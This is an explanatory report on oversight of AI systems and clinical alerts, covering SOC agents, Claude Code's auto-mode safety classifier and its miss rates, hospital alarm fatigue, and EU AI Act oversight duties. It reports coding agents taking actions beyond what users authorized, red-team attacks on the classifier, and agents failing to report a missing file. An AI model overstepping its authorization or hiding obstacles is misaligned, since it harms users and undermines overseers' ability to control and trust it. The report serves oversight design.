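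Some missed attacks have a cause that designers can fix. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested several AI systems on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which were attacks. When the systems searched a company's records and found nothing, they often took the lack of results as a sign that the alert was harmless and dismissed the attack. For each of the five existing approaches, at least 97 of the 225 attack investigations included an empty search. A new system, AIDA, had empty searches in only ten attack investigations and missed seven attacks in total, four of them after an empty search.

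### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them.

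Anthropic tested for fatigue with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This is stronger evidence of fatigue than an override rate, because every tester should have refused the request.

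In August the company began replacing most of the requests with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier blocked 89.0% of the commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 commands that people had approved and allowed six that people had stopped. Using both the classifier and human review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

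The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Anthropic sells the product, and a model graded the harm.

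The classifier first runs a fast filter on each action that simpler rules haven't already allowed, then runs a slower check on whatever the filter flags. The table shows Anthropic's results for an earlier version.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

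The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted this because constant blocking would make the tool hard to use. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized. An employee had refused each action at the time, or someone had flagged it later. Actions that nobody noticed aren't in the sample, so the true miss rate could be higher.

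In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay attention when a request covers a whole task. However, they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

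### Whether filters hide true warnings

Filtering can hide a true alert that even a tired nurse might have noticed, but showing every alert doesn't protect patients if staff stop reading them. Whether a filter helps depends on how much it improves the response to the alerts that remain. Suppose staff act on 30% of true alerts, and a filter hides 10% of the true alerts along with most of the false ones. If staff then act on 60% of the true alerts they see, they will respond to 54% of all true alerts, and the filter is well worth having. If they act on only 32% of those they see, they will respond to about 29% of all true alerts, slightly fewer than without the filter.

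Studies that report only a fall in the number of alerts can't distinguish between these two outcomes. Two examples are Clickbusters and *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, in which filters cut the median from 74 alerts per patient per day to five. No clinic could respond to 74, so some filtering was necessary, but the reduction alone doesn't show whether the filters kept the right alerts.

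A badly designed filter can remove most of a model's value. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to reduce fatigue. The model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. The researchers think early false alarms silenced later alerts, closer to the onset of sepsis. The loss may be smaller in practice, because a nurse who examines a patient after the first alert may keep watching without a second one.

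Human reviewers also discard some true alerts when they filter, so human review doesn't guarantee that fewer warnings get lost. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team whose analysts recognize 90% of real attacks. When they review every alert instead of about one in eight, the false alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

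It is harder to answer the objection that filtering moves the oversight problem up a level, since somebody has to choose the filter's threshold and notice when it stops working. A filter also repeats the same mistake every time, while 20 nurses are likely to make different ones. In Claude Code, an Anthropic model checks the actions of another Anthropic model, so the two could share a blind spot. Outside testing reduces this risk. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier and recommended improvements, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

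Overseeing one filter is still easier than overseeing thousands of hurried decisions, as long as someone keeps and checks the hidden alerts. A random sample can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If a hospital hides 70,000 alerts a week, reviews 300 of them and finds no true ones, up to about 1% could still be true, or 700 a week. The hospital should therefore also check whether the filter hid a warning about any patient who came to harm.

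## Designing oversight for organizations with little capacity

Kaiser Permanente paid for a rapid-response nurse around the clock in each of its 21 hospitals. A rural hospital or a town's benefits office usually can't afford comparable staffing, but it can buy much the same AI. In the European Union, many such organizations will soon be legally required to oversee the AI systems they use, however few staff they have.

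### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act splits oversight of a high-risk system between the provider, which develops it, and the organization that deploys it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

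The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deploying organization's duties. The organization must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents immediately. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

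Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reports the Commission's view that a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person checks its output.

None of these duties applies yet. Most would have started on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
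|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as sorting job applications | From December 2, 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as many medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

Older systems are those already on the market or in use when the duties start, so a private hospital that installs an alert in 2027 and doesn't change its design might never have to meet these duties. This gives the hospital a reason to put off redesigning a bad alert.

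A tool that warns of deteriorating patients would probably come under the August 2028 date. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. The rules for hospitals may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to make medical device law the main framework for such AI.

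Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. That standard covers quality management at AI providers, so it offers little help to a hospital deciding how many nurses it needs to respond to an alert.

### What nobody has to prove

Neither article limits how many alerts one person may receive or sets a deadline for responding. A deploying organization also doesn't have to show, before switching a system on, that its overseers can act on the warnings. Article 14 sets a minimum number of staff only for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

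Otherwise, the deploying organization is free to organize its own staff. A hospital could appoint a trained doctor with full authority to override the system, keep every log, and appear to comply even though that doctor is off duty at night. A regulator might argue that "necessary support" includes enough staff to respond at night. No court has ruled on this, since the duties haven't taken effect. The amended Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, but these probably won't be binding, since the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explicitly aren't.

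Some of the requirements are also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists among the key requirements that a reviewer remains aware of automation bias. Establishing this is much harder than testing a stop button, which an inspector can do by pressing it.

The July amendments also weakened a broader duty. Organizations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. The training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

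### Describing oversight and testing it

A hospital that wants to do more than the law requires can begin by writing down who is responsible for what. Gaube and colleagues offer a template that separates a task, such as reading head scans with an AI tool, from the oversight of that task. For both, the hospital describes the work, the technology, the people and the organization around them. It then sets out how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

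The hospital repeats this for individual results, for faults that build up over weeks, and for compliance with laws and contracts. A small hospital may learn most from the boxes it can't fill in. If nobody can say who would notice the tool slowly becoming less accurate, the hospital has found a gap in its oversight before a patient is harmed.

Filling in the template well takes people who know the work, the technology and the rules, and a small hospital may only have people who know the work. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four cases, including air traffic control and insulin delivery. It helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they didn't test whether oversight worked better afterward.

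Kasneci and Kasneci want organizations to test whether reviewers can change an outcome. They recommend a minimum amount of time for each review, access to the original evidence, and clear routes for overriding and escalating. They also want organizations to make one named person responsible for the whole system's safety and to set failure thresholds at which the system must be withdrawn. One measure they suggest is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

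Planting errors takes fairly little effort, but it gives a small organization only an imprecise estimate of how many errors its reviewers catch. Suppose a benefits office plants 30 wrong recommendations over three months and its reviewers catch 12. The detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. That is enough to disprove a claim that reviewers catch nearly everything, but the interval is too wide to show whether next year's training helped. The office also has to remove each planted error before it affects a real claimant.

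### Before the system goes live

An organization should first measure how many warnings its staff can handle, ideally before signing a contract. It can time how long staff take to investigate a warning, then work out how many they could investigate on the worst-staffed shift. An average over the whole week would hide the nights when nobody is free. The measurement takes a few days of work, and the organization should treat the result as optimistic because people may work faster when they are being timed.

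Next, the hospital can run the system silently, so that it scores real patients and logs its alerts but nobody on the ward sees them. This gives the hospital its own alert count and positive predictive value. It can't safely rely on figures from other hospitals. Michigan and Emory, for example, needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases with the same model. The hospital can also check how often staff had already noticed the problem by the time the alert would have sounded.

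Running the system silently raises an ethical problem, because it may correctly flag a patient whom nobody then helps. The hospital should set an end date in advance and end the silent run early if the alerts prove clearly better than its staff. A silent run also can't show how nurses will respond to alerts they can see.

With these figures, the hospital can cap alerts at a number its staff can handle, usually by raising the threshold. The system will then miss some patients it could have flagged. Whoever sets the cap should write down how many cases the hospital expects to miss, so that ward staff don't take the lack of an alert as proof that a patient is safe.

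Oil refineries and chemical plants have long had to limit alarms for the same reason. Two widely used guides, ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, call for plants to measure the number of alarms per operator and keep it within a target. They also reserve alarms for situations that need an operator's response, and a hospital could apply that test to each of its existing alerts. The industrial targets don't transfer well to hospitals, because a control room operator sits in front of the alarm panel for most of a shift, while a nurse may be washing a patient two rooms away from the screen.

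### When an alert arrives

Each alert needs one named recipient per shift, and the system needs an owner who can change the threshold or switch it off without waiting for a committee. The owner must have a deputy to cover absences. But naming a person makes it easier to blame them for a failure that understaffing caused. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for decisions that designers or managers made. An owner who has asked for more staff in writing, and received a written refusal, has some protection.

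If somebody cancels an alert, everyone who got the alert should get the cancellation through the same channel and just as prominently. At Kenwood High School, the principal overlooked a cancellation and reported the alert to police. Sending cancellations this way adds a second round of messages, which is a good reason to send the original alert to fewer people.

The hospital also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. With an AI agent that makes payments, the safe default may be to block the payment until someone is free. A deteriorating patient can't wait, so the alert has to move to someone else after a fixed time. If it went to a nurse, a doctor and a manager in turn, and each independently answered 80% of alerts, all three would miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But an emergency that occupies the nurse will often occupy the doctor too, so the last person on the list should be outside the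 building. The hospital should pay that person for taking night calls, some of which will be false alarms.

Drills show whether the plan works at night with the staff on duty. A manager triggers a test alert and records how long it takes somebody to reach the bed. Drills take nurses away from patients, so a small hospital can't run many, and a few successes prove little. Even after ten drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%. Drills are better at exposing basic faults, such as an outdated pager number.

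### When responses get worse

Staff may answer promptly in the first month and much less often by the sixth. The hospital should therefore agree in advance when to withdraw the alert, before anyone's reputation depends on keeping it. For example, the alert's owner might switch it off if staff answer fewer than 80% of alerts within 30 minutes for two months in a row. With 30 alerts a month, a ward that normally answers 90% in time would fall below 80% by chance in about one month in 40, so chance would rarely explain two such months in a row.

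Speed alone is a weak measure, because a nurse can respond quickly just by clicking "acknowledge". The owner should also review what happened to every patient whose alert turned out to be true. A small hospital may have only a handful of these patients each month.

Withdrawing an alert is risky if staff have come to depend on it. Gaube and colleagues point out that using AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. If a ward stopped its own observation rounds when it got the alert, losing the alert would leave it worse off than before. Keeping the rounds takes up some of the time the alert was supposed to save, but the ward can then rely on them if the hospital switches the alert off.

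### An invented hospital without a night team

In this invented example, a 60-bed hospital is considering an alert for patients who are likely to deteriorate within 12 hours. During the day, a response nurse with no other patients can investigate 12 alerts. At night, the senior ward nurse has time for two, and one doctor covers both the wards and the emergency department.

The hospital runs the system silently for 60 days. At the vendor's usual threshold, the system produces an average of six alerts by day and six by night. The response nurse can easily handle the daytime alerts, so the hospital can deploy the system by day if the alerts give her useful warning.

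Over the 60 days, 36 patients deteriorate at night, and the usual threshold flags 24 of them. The table compares that threshold with a higher one, and with having a remote nurse screen the alerts first.

| Night arrangement | Alerts reaching the ward | True alerts among them | True alerts the nurse has time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 360 | 24 | about 8 |
| Higher threshold | 60 | 12 | about 11 |
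| Remote nurse screens alerts | 77 | 21 | about 18 |

The ward nurse has time for two alerts a night. At the lower threshold she gets about six and has to pick two at random. The higher threshold flags half as many of the patients who deteriorate, but she reaches more of them because she usually has time for every alert. The hospital sets it to produce an average of one alert a night because, if alerts arrive independently, an average of two would overload her on about a third of nights. An average of one would overload her on only about 8%.

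The remote nurse is better still, but the hospital can't afford its own. Covering 12 hours every night takes 84 hours a week, or 2.1 full-time nurses before vacations and sick leave. If six similar hospitals shared the service, each would pay for about a third of a nurse. The nurse on duty would receive 36 alerts a night, which would fill half her shift at ten minutes each. The table is based on the assumption that she rules out five in six false alarms from the patients' charts and wrongly dismisses three of the 24 true alerts.

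Sharing a remote nurse works only if someone at the hospital can act on her call. If night drills show that the doctor often can't leave the emergency department, and no other hospital will accept a transfer before morning, the hospital should decline the night alert under any of these arrangements. It should also decline if the silent run shows that ward nurses had already called the doctor about nearly all the patients the system flagged. In either case, the money might do more good paying for another night nurse.

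If the hospital deploys the system only by day, it has to make it obvious to staff that the system switches off at eight in the evening. In the laboratory experiments, people with a reliable alarm turned their attention to other work while it was silent. A nurse who is used to the daytime alert could do the same at midnight, when the alert is silent because the system is off.

The hospital's figures are also less certain than they look in the table. The higher threshold flagged 12 of 36 patients, or 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 50%. The six hospitals could get a more precise estimate by pooling their silent runs, if their patients are similar enough.

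### Whether weak organizations should wait

An organization with few specialists may have the most to gain from AI, because the system can supply knowledge that nobody there has. Waiting to adopt AI also risks the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described. In a Korean study that wasn't randomized, fewer sepsis patients died after smaller hospitals introduced an AI warning system.

However, a weak organization is less likely to notice when a system harms people. Poor independent hospitals were less likely to check their models locally. The extra deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals in the kidney trial may have been chance, but they are still a concern, as are the results of studies of early warning scores in poorer countries.

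Much of the disagreement may come from treating all AI tools alike. Some tools inform a decision that a person is about to make anyway. For example, a rural doctor deciding whether to transfer a patient with a head injury could use an AI reading of the scan when no radiologist is available. This takes little extra time, though the doctor may be unable to tell when the reading is wrong. Other tools, such as a system that monitors every patient around the clock, create new work that a hospital without spare staff can't do.

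A weak organization therefore has a better case for adopting the first kind of tool early and waiting on the second. This is an inference from the rest of the evidence, because no trial has compared the two kinds at hospitals with different levels of staffing. While it waits, a hospital can join a silent run with its neighbors, which will show how the system performs on its own patients and leave its staff better able to question a vendor later.

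### Whether the developer or the deployer should be responsible

The case for putting the duty on developers is that they know how their systems fail and can spread the cost of safer design over many customers. A hospital with one IT manager can't investigate why a model misses sepsis in older patients. Making the hospital responsible could mean blaming it for a problem it can't fix.

A developer can't see that a small hospital has one doctor on duty at night, and the developer can't hire another. If the law made developers responsible for every unanswered alert, they might refuse to sell to small hospitals, or send more alerts so that nobody could accuse them of failing to warn.

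*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but because it focuses on providers, it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. Context includes much of what a deploying organization controls. A reviewer who understands automation bias will still accept bad advice if her manager allows her 15 seconds per case.

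The Act already allows providers to identify oversight measures for the deploying organization to carry out, and it requires that organization to follow the instructions for use. A provider could therefore state how many alerts to expect per 100 patients, how long each takes to investigate, and how quickly a clinician must be able to reach the patient. A hospital that couldn't meet those conditions at night would know before buying the system that it shouldn't use it then.

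Providers have reasons to set the staffing requirements in such instructions both too low and too high. A demanding requirement would reduce their sales, but one that no hospital could meet would help them in court. A regulator could limit both problems by asking providers to base the figures on hospitals that already use the system.

Some oversight failures begin in the model, where a deploying organization can do little about them. If an AI agent can't open a file it needs and doesn't report this, even a well-staffed team has nothing to respond to. Before relying on an agent's reports, a company can at least run a simple test: remove a file the agent needs and check whether it reports that the file is missing.
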